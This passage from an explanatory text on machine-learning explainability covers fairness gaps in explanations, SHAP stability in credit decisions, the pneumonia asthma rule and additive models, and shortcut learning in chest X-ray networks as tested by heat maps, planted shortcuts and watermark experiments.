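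Covariate shift, leaving out a relevant feature, and a difference between the groups in how the features relate to the outcome each increased the differences in explanation quality between groups. Mhasawade and colleagues do not list sample size among the causes in their summary of the results. This makes sense given the design, because a model can learn a rule from the larger group if the same rule holds for both, but it cannot learn how people behave in a range where it has seen few cases. A lender could create a gap like this in its data by refusing all low earners from one district for years, because it would have no repayment records for them.

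Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps in some settings by giving groups equal weight in the data used to train the explanation. This need not conflict with the result from Mhasawade and colleagues, who varied the data used to train the model itself. A simple surrogate cannot match a complex model everywhere, so it tends to fit the larger group first. Giving the smaller group more weight can correct that, although it did not remove the gaps completely.

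Model complexity also matters. Mhasawade and colleagues found larger effects for neural networks than for linear models. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which included data on German borrowers, neural networks accounted for 63.6% of the significant gaps on one measure of fidelity. This is expected because LIME's linear approximation fits a nearly linear model better. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports that, for a given model, different explanation methods often favoured the same gender, so switching from LIME to SHAP may not close a lender's gap.

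Explanations in plain language can have the same fault. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined texts in which language models explain a prediction to the person it affects. Certain feature values, rather than a person's group, triggered the language models' errors, but those values were more common in some groups than in others. Hiding an applicant's sex or race from the language model would not prevent this.

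A model's accuracy can differ between groups even when its explanations are similar. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), a study of eye disease screening, found that similar image regions influenced the model across ethnic groups, although its performance varied considerably. But the comparison included only correctly classified images, so different regions may have influenced the model when it made mistakes. The study also measured how similar the explanations were between groups, not their fidelity to the model.

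### Reasons for a refusal

Lenders in the United States have to give refused applicants specific reasons. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested whether SHAP could give consistent reasons. They trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, 22% of which defaulted, and changed only the random seed. The AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. The stability of a variable's rank depended on its importance, and variables of middling importance changed rank from model to model. These ranks are based on averages over all customers, and one person's reasons may vary more.

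In the five-feature example above, a lender that had to name two reasons would name D and B in the first run, and D and C in the next two. The applicant could be fairly sure that D counts against them under any of these models, but should not put a lot of effort into improving B.

LIME can also give different reasons for the same decision by the same model when it is run again, because it creates its altered copies of the applicant's data at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) showed this on credit data. A lender can reduce this variation by using more copies, but no setting in LIME or SHAP will remove the variation that comes from retraining the model on different defaulters.

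A reason that changes when the model is retrained can still be accurate, because it has to come from the model that made the decision. Replacing it with a more consistent one would make the rejection letter less accurate. The lender should instead stabilise the model, for example by collecting data on more defaulters or limiting the weight of very large loans, and check the explanation's fidelity separately for groups with few records. It can also retrain the model several times on data with the lender's actual default rate and record how often each reason stays near the top of an applicant's list. If a reason appears there in only a third of the runs, the letter can still name it, but the lender should not tell the applicant that improving on it will lead to a loan next year.

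## A readable pneumonia model trained on selectively treated patients

An explanation can mislead the people who act on it even when collecting more cases has made it more stable. In the 1990s, a project to predict deaths from pneumonia produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule correctly summarized the hospital records, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

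Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The records covered 46 features from the start of the stay, such as age, asthma, temperature and blood test results. The researchers trained eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a set of if-then rules, on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

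Each of the eight models selected patients it predicted would survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. When a model selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, and this was true of every model. For selections of 10% to 60% of patients, the death rates differed by at most one percentage point between models.

Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide for this project. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, generated a series of rule sets from the same records. The most accurate one classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it rated almost everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated low risk. A rule set that met this requirement was only 44.6%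 accurate, because it rated most survivors as high risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later described how the rule learner had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with a history of asthma directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general, although their risk would have been much higher without it. The 1995 paper does not print the asthma rule, and the 2015 paper gives no figures for intensive care admissions, so this explanation relies on the accounts of people who knew the project, including Caruana, who worked on the 1997 study. The pattern is better documented, because Caruana's group found it again when they trained a new model on the same patients.

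### Why the neural network stayed out of the trial

The neural network was a strong candidate for the project's planned clinical trial because it was the most accurate model. According to Caruana and colleagues, its AUC on these records was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's 0.843. The gap was larger on another dataset, where the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

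The larger gap exaggerates how much less accurate a readable model had to be. It comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. A rule-based model scored 0.851, not significantly below the neural network's 0.863.

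The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew they could correct this by leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling these patients as deaths. They rejected the network because they could not check it for other such patterns. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially intensive treatment and therefore appear to be at low risk.

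Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its weight for asthma was visible and easy to change. The project therefore went ahead only with models that people could read. This was reasonable given the small difference in accuracy on the larger dataset.

### An invented hospital

The following invented numbers describe a hospital where doctors send most pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care and most without asthma to an ordinary ward. Within each group, who goes to intensive care is random.

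| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| With asthma | Both | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8,000 | 960 | 12% |
| Without asthma | Both | 9,000 | 1,000 | 11.1% |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients given the same kind of care, but less often overall because 90% of them get intensive care. A model that knows only whether a patient has asthma predicts a risk of 7% for those who do and 11.1% for those who don't. Both predictions are correct as long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. But if a manager concludes from the 7% that patients with asthma don't need intensive care and withdraws it, 250 of every 1,000 will die instead of 70.

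Testing the model on more patients from this hospital would not reveal the problem, because those patients would have received the same selective care. The dangerous version of the model would even score higher on such a test. With asthma as its only feature, the model has an AUC of 0.519. If an expert reverses the effect so that asthma raises the predicted risk, as it should when deciding who can go to an ordinary ward, the AUC drops to 0.481.

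The model's predictions would become wrong only after the hospital changed its care. That change would alter the relation between asthma and death, which is an example of concept drift. The drift would appear in new records, but only after patients had died because of the model.

Recording the type of care would solve the problem in the invented hospital, because an analyst could compare the 25% death rate with the 12%. It would not have been enough for the real data, because doctors choose a treatment based partly on signs that may not be in the records, and the database of 14,199 patients included nobody who had stayed at home.

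The researchers knew about this limitation. Both the 1995 and the 1997 papers state the assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption may hold for a healthy 25-year-old, but it fails for patients whose risk is low because of hospital treatment. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that the ideal data would come from assigning patients to home or hospital at random, which would be unethical.

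The 2005 study included patients whom doctors had treated at home, but it still relied on a version of the assumption. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients. Of those 394, five (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with 1.8% of the patients whom doctors had sent home. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the researchers assumed that they would have done equally well at home. If hospital treatment had prevented a bad outcome in only five of those 132, the rate for the network's recommendations would have been 2.5%, higher than the doctors' 1.8%. The estimate that the network could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States depends on the same assumption.

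### One curve per feature

Caruana's group returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model (GAM), the type of model that adds up one curve per feature and that insurers use for pricing. For a yes/no outcome such as death, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve giving one feature's contribution. The left side is the log-odds, so any value of the sum corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

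A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. In the pneumonia model, the age curve adds about 0.35 at age 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all other features contribute nothing, the sum for an 86-year-old with a temperature that high is −0.85, a risk of 30%. A doctor can do this calculation from the graphs and see how much each feature contributed.

Traditional GAMs use splines, smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. Caruana and colleagues instead built each curve from many small decision trees, which can also produce sudden steps. They trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data, averaged the results and used the spread to draw error bars. They then added ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, bringing the total to 56. A reader can view each pair term as a heat map.

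*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* makes the general point that adding up separate curves keeps a model readable but limits its flexibility. On the pneumonia data, this limit did not reduce accuracy:

| Model | AUC | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.846 | No |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | No |
| GAM | 0.854 | Yes |
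| GAM with pairs of features | 0.858 | Yes |

The abstract of Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, so the project's researchers would not have had to choose between accuracy and readability if this method had been available.

The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. An expert can delete this term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues present this as a repair the model makes possible, but do not report that any hospital used the edited version.

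The size of the correction has to come from outside the data. In the invented hospital, asthma changes the log-odds by −0.51, but the right value for a decision about ordinary care is +0.89. Deleting the term sets the effect to zero, which removes the false reassurance but still assigns patients with asthma the average risk of 10.7% instead of 25%. If the hospital had put every patient with asthma in intensive care, its records would contain no information about the right value.

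If the expert deletes the asthma term from the finished model, the other curves stay the same. If the researchers instead remove asthma from the data and retrain, related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect, making the same mistake harder to see.

### What the doctors could and could not notice

The asthma term had perfect fidelity, because an additive model makes its predictions by adding up its curves. It was also a valid description of who died in these hospitals under existing care. But it was not a valid guide to treatment, because it did not describe what would happen to patients with asthma if they received less care. A hospital could safely use the unedited model to forecast deaths while its treatment stayed the same, but not to decide whom to send home.

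The graph for asthma looks like any other in the model, and it stood out only because people with medical knowledge found it implausible. Two less surprising terms in the same model lower the predicted risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. Nobody had recognised these two problems in the 1990s, even though the project had readable models then.

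Reading the curves can also reveal problems with the data. The heart rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, which applied to 91% of patients.

Caruana (2017) argued in a keynote that even an AUC of 0.95 doesn't make a medical model safe, and that an expert must be able to understand and edit the model before it is used. The pneumonia case supports this, but it also shows the limits of expert review. An expert who corrects only what looks wrong will leave plausible errors in place and may delete a surprising effect that is real. Review also becomes harder as models grow. A doctor can look through 56 graphs, but the same researchers built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. They suggested sorting its terms by importance or looking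 at those that matter most for a single patient.

### Different curves from the same patients

The curves an expert sees when reviewing an additive model may depend on the training method. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several methods on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. The four best methods had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their curves could lead to opposite conclusions.

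On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a spline model showed a strong effect of race. A tree model showed almost none, although its AUC was nearly the same (0.745 against 0.743). The tree method chose the most informative feature at every step, so other features could take the place of race, as in the wage model described earlier. Another version of the tree method, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), takes the features in turn and showed a larger effect of race.

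The true curves are unknown for real data, so Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from curves they knew. They trained five kinds of additive model on real patients' features and outcomes, then treated each model in turn as the truth and used it to generate new outcomes for the same patients. They then trained every method on these new outcomes and measured the average distance between its curves and the true ones. They scaled the results so that the best method on a dataset scored 100 and the worst scored 0, and reported each method's lowest score across the five versions of the truth.

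| Method | AUC on the real pneumonia data | Lowest score for recovering the true curves |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| Fused lasso (flat curves with few jumps) | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 3.6 |
| XGBoost with one split per tree | 0.850 | 60.2 |
| Trees that always choose the best feature | 0.847 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.837 | 0 |

Splines were almost as accurate as the best methods on the real data, but they were nearly the worst at recovering at least one set of true curves. The scores are relative, so 3.6 does not mean that only 3.6% of the explanation was right. The test also could not have exposed the asthma problem, because its true curves came from models trained on the same selectively treated patients. A method could recover those curves perfectly and still show that asthma lowers risk.

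The choice of method also affects whether a reader can see the influence of treatment. In data on intensive care patients, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. Splines smoothed the dips away, and the fused lasso did not show them either. The explanation is plausible but calls for caution, because in simulated data where the true curve was smooth, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

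Curves also differ because features are correlated. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆. X₅ was the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. They trained additive models in which small neural networks form the curves. The typical error was 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so an analyst could hardly tell from accuracy whether X₃ or X₅ affected the outcome directly.

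Some methods try to prevent this by penalising curves whose values are correlated. Zhang and colleagues found that the curves could still be related nonlinearly, which made it hard to separate the features' contributions. They recommend giving experts several good models instead of one, in line with the research on Rashomon sets. This would help with the choice between X₃ and X₅, but not with asthma if having asthma lowered the predicted risk in all the good models.

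*BAM* (2026) restricts each curve to a short formula, on the grounds that free-form curves can be hard to interpret. But short formulas, like splines, may miss sudden changes such as those at treatment thresholds.

### From an explanation to a hypothesis

Accurate predictions and a faithful explanation were not enough to show how asthma affects pneumonia. This fits the argument from the first section that accuracy and fidelity together cannot establish validity, which Nick Oh and Helen Jin make in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Their paper is about explanations added to opaque models, but the argument holds even when fidelity is perfect, so it also applies to readable models.

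Testing in more places helps only if the misleading pattern does not hold in at least one of them. The asthma model would probably fail in a region where hospitals treated patients with asthma like everyone else. But if every hospital gave them intensive care, the model would pass every test, because the records would include no patients with asthma who received ordinary care. Oh and Jin make the same point about medical images, where a patient's position may correlate with the diagnosis in every hospital that researchers can test.

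An explanation that proves nothing can still be useful by suggesting a hypothesis. Oh and Jin discuss versions of this view by the philosophers Sullivan and Zednik. They accept it only if something outside the model supports the hypothesis or makes it testable, such as established theory, evidence from a similar case that scientists already understand, or an experiment.

From the pneumonia model's graphs for chronic lung disease and chest pain, researchers could ask specifically whether these patients had received earlier or more intensive treatment. Hospital records of admission times and intensive care could help answer that question. The asthma term was useful in the same way because it led people to ask why a dangerous condition appeared to protect patients.

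Whether a model improves decisions is a separate question, which Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 to test with a randomized trial. Some doctors, chosen at random, would have access to the model when deciding where to treat patients, and the others would not. Researchers would then compare how many patients in each group stayed at home and how well they did. Unlike a test on old records, such a trial shows what happens when decisions change. But if the asthma rule had still been in the model, the trial would have put patients with asthma at risk.

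## Medical images with shortcuts that explanations reveal or miss

The pneumonia model had a separate graph for asthma, so a doctor could find the misleading term and delete it. A neural network that classifies X-rays has no such term, so researchers have to use post hoc explanations or experiments on the network to infer whether it has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. The usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of the image by its influence on the prediction.

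Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Their first dataset imitated those in the earlier studies. All 312 positive X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of images from scientific publications and the web. Almost all the negative ones came from ChestX-ray14, an archive of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. DeGrave and his co-authors call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the two sources also separates positive from negative images. A network that recognised only the source of an image would have an AUC above 0.999 on these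 data.

The second dataset looked safer because its negative images came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its positive images from several hospitals in the same region. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both, with the results below.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
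| Hospitals in the Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the other dataset, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Simpler models had a similar problem. The researchers also checked whether the two datasets defined the disease differently, since images in publications are likely to show signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. They relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The AUC of networks trained on these labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74 on the other dataset.

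Published networks had the same weakness. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three of them. All had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but misclassified many images from elsewhere. A clinical review of 500 heat maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in both lungs typical of COVID-19. Because the maps came from COVIDx test images, they showed signs of the problem without data from a new hospital, even though the networks scored well on those images.

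### Changing the images to check the maps

DeGrave and colleagues made their heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an image x with reference images x′, here the negative images from the training data. The credit for pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output. The method takes this average over many references and over many blends between each reference and the image. For a linear model with independent features, the credits equal the SHAP values.

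Some maps highlighted the lungs, and others highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The style of the letters and the positioning of patients differed between the sources.

The researchers then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. One network alters the image while another tries to distinguish the result from a real X-ray, and a penalty trains the reverse conversion to restore the original. The alterations made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but they often also changed letters and borders. On the altered images, the COVID-19 networks' AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the networks now assigned most of them to the opposite class. The alterations must therefore have included most of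 the features that the networks relied on, but this test can't show how much the networks relied on the lungs rather than the letters and borders.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped only the side markers between a positive and a negative image. For the negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features were enough to keep that prediction. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's probability as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's probability as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners raised the predicted probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 119. These are single examples, but they show that the marker and shoulder position influenced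 those predictions, which a heat map alone could only suggest.

Like the asthma rule, a shortcut for COVID-19 may hold at more than one hospital. The researchers found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a network trained at one can use sex as a shortcut without its score falling at the other. The remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how much the network had learned about the disease.

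According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researchers suspected from the start that the COVID-19 networks relied on something other than disease, because all the positive images came from one dataset and all the negatives from another. They therefore knew what kind of difference to look for, and an examiner without that suspicion would have more trouble finding the shortcut.

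### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that harder task by planting shortcuts in the training data. They used hand X-rays, from which a network estimates the stage of bone development, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of different dog breeds. They gave the training images of one class a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH".

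To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the tagged class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution. They made heat maps with four methods based on gradients, that is, on how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
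- Concept activation. The examiner names a concept and supplies examples of it, such as images with a tag. The method then estimates how much a class prediction depends on that concept.
- Training-example ranking. The method lists the training images that most influenced the result for a given test image.

For heat maps, they measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a spurious network, one that relies on the tag, highlights only the tag. Each cell in the table gives the similarity to that ideal map, first for a spurious network and then for a normal network that ignored the tag. All the images had tags.

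| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the tag was highlighted more strongly when the network did not rely on it. A bright tag on one of these maps was therefore little help in judging whether the network relied on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

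### Known and unknown shortcuts

An examiner who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks for untagged images. For hand images, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that an examiner would not notice an unknown tag from the maps.

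The conclusion is right, but maps with a similarity of 0.37 are visibly different, so the low scores need explaining. The reported results do not include the similarity between the maps of two normal networks. Apicella and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights can produce different attributions even when trained on the same data, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the tag. In practice, an examiner also has no normal network to compare with the suspect one. The image has no tag, so the map cannot highlight one.

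Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes if the examiner tested for them, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the examiner tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. The ranking of training examples responded to all three shortcuts, but only if the examiner chose a test image that contained the shortcut and knew what to look for in the list.

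Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
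|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had received a warning and used concept activation rejected the spurious network. Heat maps helped somewhat, lowering the median answer from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided examiner might well approve the network for hospital use.

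*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published later in 2022, challenges this pessimism. It proposes a common scale for all types of explanation and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain a trace of the shortcut that a statistical comparison detects but a person looking at a few maps from one network cannot recognise.

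To check whether a network relies on a known, visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the shortcut and requesting the explanation for the class it favours. A knee X-ray without a tag, or a map for the wrong class, does not test whether a network relies on tags.

### What a location leaves out

A heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not which property of that area matters. If the lungs are bright on a map, the model could be using cloudy tissue, image contrast or a difference in lung shape between men and women.

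In some networks, the connection between the map and the prediction is exact. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point this out for networks whose last step averages evidence over the image. For such a network, the score z of a class is

z = b + average of M(u,v) over all positions

where b is a constant and M is the class activation map. Grad-CAM, one of the most common heat maps, is the positive part of M. The map therefore divides the score among places. If a network confidently predicts a disease that the patient doesn't have, the evidence adds up to a high score and can lie in the lungs, just as it would for a correct prediction.

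Shortcuts such as blur, brightness and contrast have no location, or cover most of the image. Suppose X-rays from one hospital are lighter, and a network has learned to classify images by their average brightness. Every pixel then has the same weight, so a map of plain gradients is a uniform grey. A map of weight × (value − reference), with a black reference image, is a copy of the X-ray. The bones are brightest in both, so a doctor could easily believe that the network had examined the ribs.

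Such shortcuts exist in real medical data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each test for one type of shortcut. If a classifier could separate COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the dataset contained that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Because it tests the data rather than a trained network, it can find a shortcut that isn't confined to one part of the image, but only if somebody has built a detector for it.

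### Watermarks and brightness

A heat map may also highlight something only because it is conspicuous. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used a heat map to discover that a classifier of horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

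The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, some with a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the confounded training data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the balanced data, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, were trained on each version with five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives average AUCs.

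| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The AUC of the networks trained on confounded data fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks kept nearly the same AUC in all the tests.

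Clark and colleagues then made heat maps with five methods and divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, regardless of the training data. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Networks trained without any watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network.

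The researchers then reversed the number code for colours, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures still contained the same information, and the networks' AUCs stayed about the same. Yet with three of the five methods, the confounded networks' maps now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A plausible reason is that these methods multiply a pixel's influence by its value, or by its difference from a reference image that is usually all zeros. A pixel with a value near zero is then given almost no importance, however much the network depends on it. The watermark's brightness can therefore cause a false alarm under one colour code and hide a real shortcut under the other.

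A second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with brightness as the shortcut. Networks that had learned this shortcut had an AUC of 0.968 on similar data and 0.643 when brightness no longer depended on the class. With four of the five explanation methods, the importance assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was and little on the training data.

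These results are serious for anyone who uses heat maps to find shortcuts, but comparing 2% to 3% with 45% to 67% is somewhat lopsided. Adding a visible object to an image is a large change, while shifting from 50% of each animal to 80% and 20% is a moderate one, and the confounded networks also used the animals. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the importance scores, so their measure could not distinguish a watermark that pushed predictions towards "dog" from one that pushed them in different directions. They also tested only one type of network and used each method's default settings.

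A stronger shortcut can be easier to see in an explanation. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier of cars and cats trained on images in which every car had a small white square in the top left corner. It was 98.0% accurate when the test images had the square and 63.0% accurate on clean images. Even on clean images, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so the two results don't conflict directly. An examiner could see from the textbook's clean images that something was wrong, because there is no good reason to look for a car in an empty corner, but the map would have looked normal with a shortcut inside the lungs.

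### Heat maps at a new hospital

Newer networks still perform worse on images from other hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several types of network on four large public datasets. All did well on new images from the dataset they were trained on and worse on the others. For networks trained on the Spanish PadChest data, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.5 on two American datasets.

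Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can at least warn about individual mistakes after such a move. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the American ChestX-ray14 data. They tested both on that data and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam.

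At the new hospitals, the networks still ranked patients fairly well. The convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings available at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those available in Hanoi. The thresholds for reporting a finding transferred much worse. At Stanford, the same network missed over 99% of cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema). Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported at the three sites were wrong, so a warning about individual mistakes would have been valuable.

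The researchers measured a heat map's plausibility by dividing the share of importance inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 90% of the importance falls inside a chest that covers 60% of the image, the result is 1.5. They then tested how well this ratio, computed from Grad-CAM, separated correct reported findings from wrong ones. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured as how far its score was above the threshold. The AUCs below are for the convolutional network.

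| Test site | Plausible heat map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Heat maps were informative only in Hanoi, which made them risky to use in a warning system tuned at the training hospital. On that hospital's data, predictions whose heat maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, after adjusting for confidence, so the system treated a plausible map as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and adding the heat map to the system lowered its AUC by 0.023. The relation also reversed for LIME and SHAP maps. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from a different mix of diseases, because the relation was close to chance for any single disease at both sites.

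For the transformer, heat maps added almost nothing at any site. Across both networks and all three sites, the results rule out the maps improving AUC by more than 0.011 for a system tuned at the training hospital. A hospital would do better to use the network's confidence. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's findings reduced the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50.3%. The study used only one measure of plausibility, and radiologists did not read the maps, so we don't know whether an expert could get more out of them.

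### Current tools for finding shortcuts

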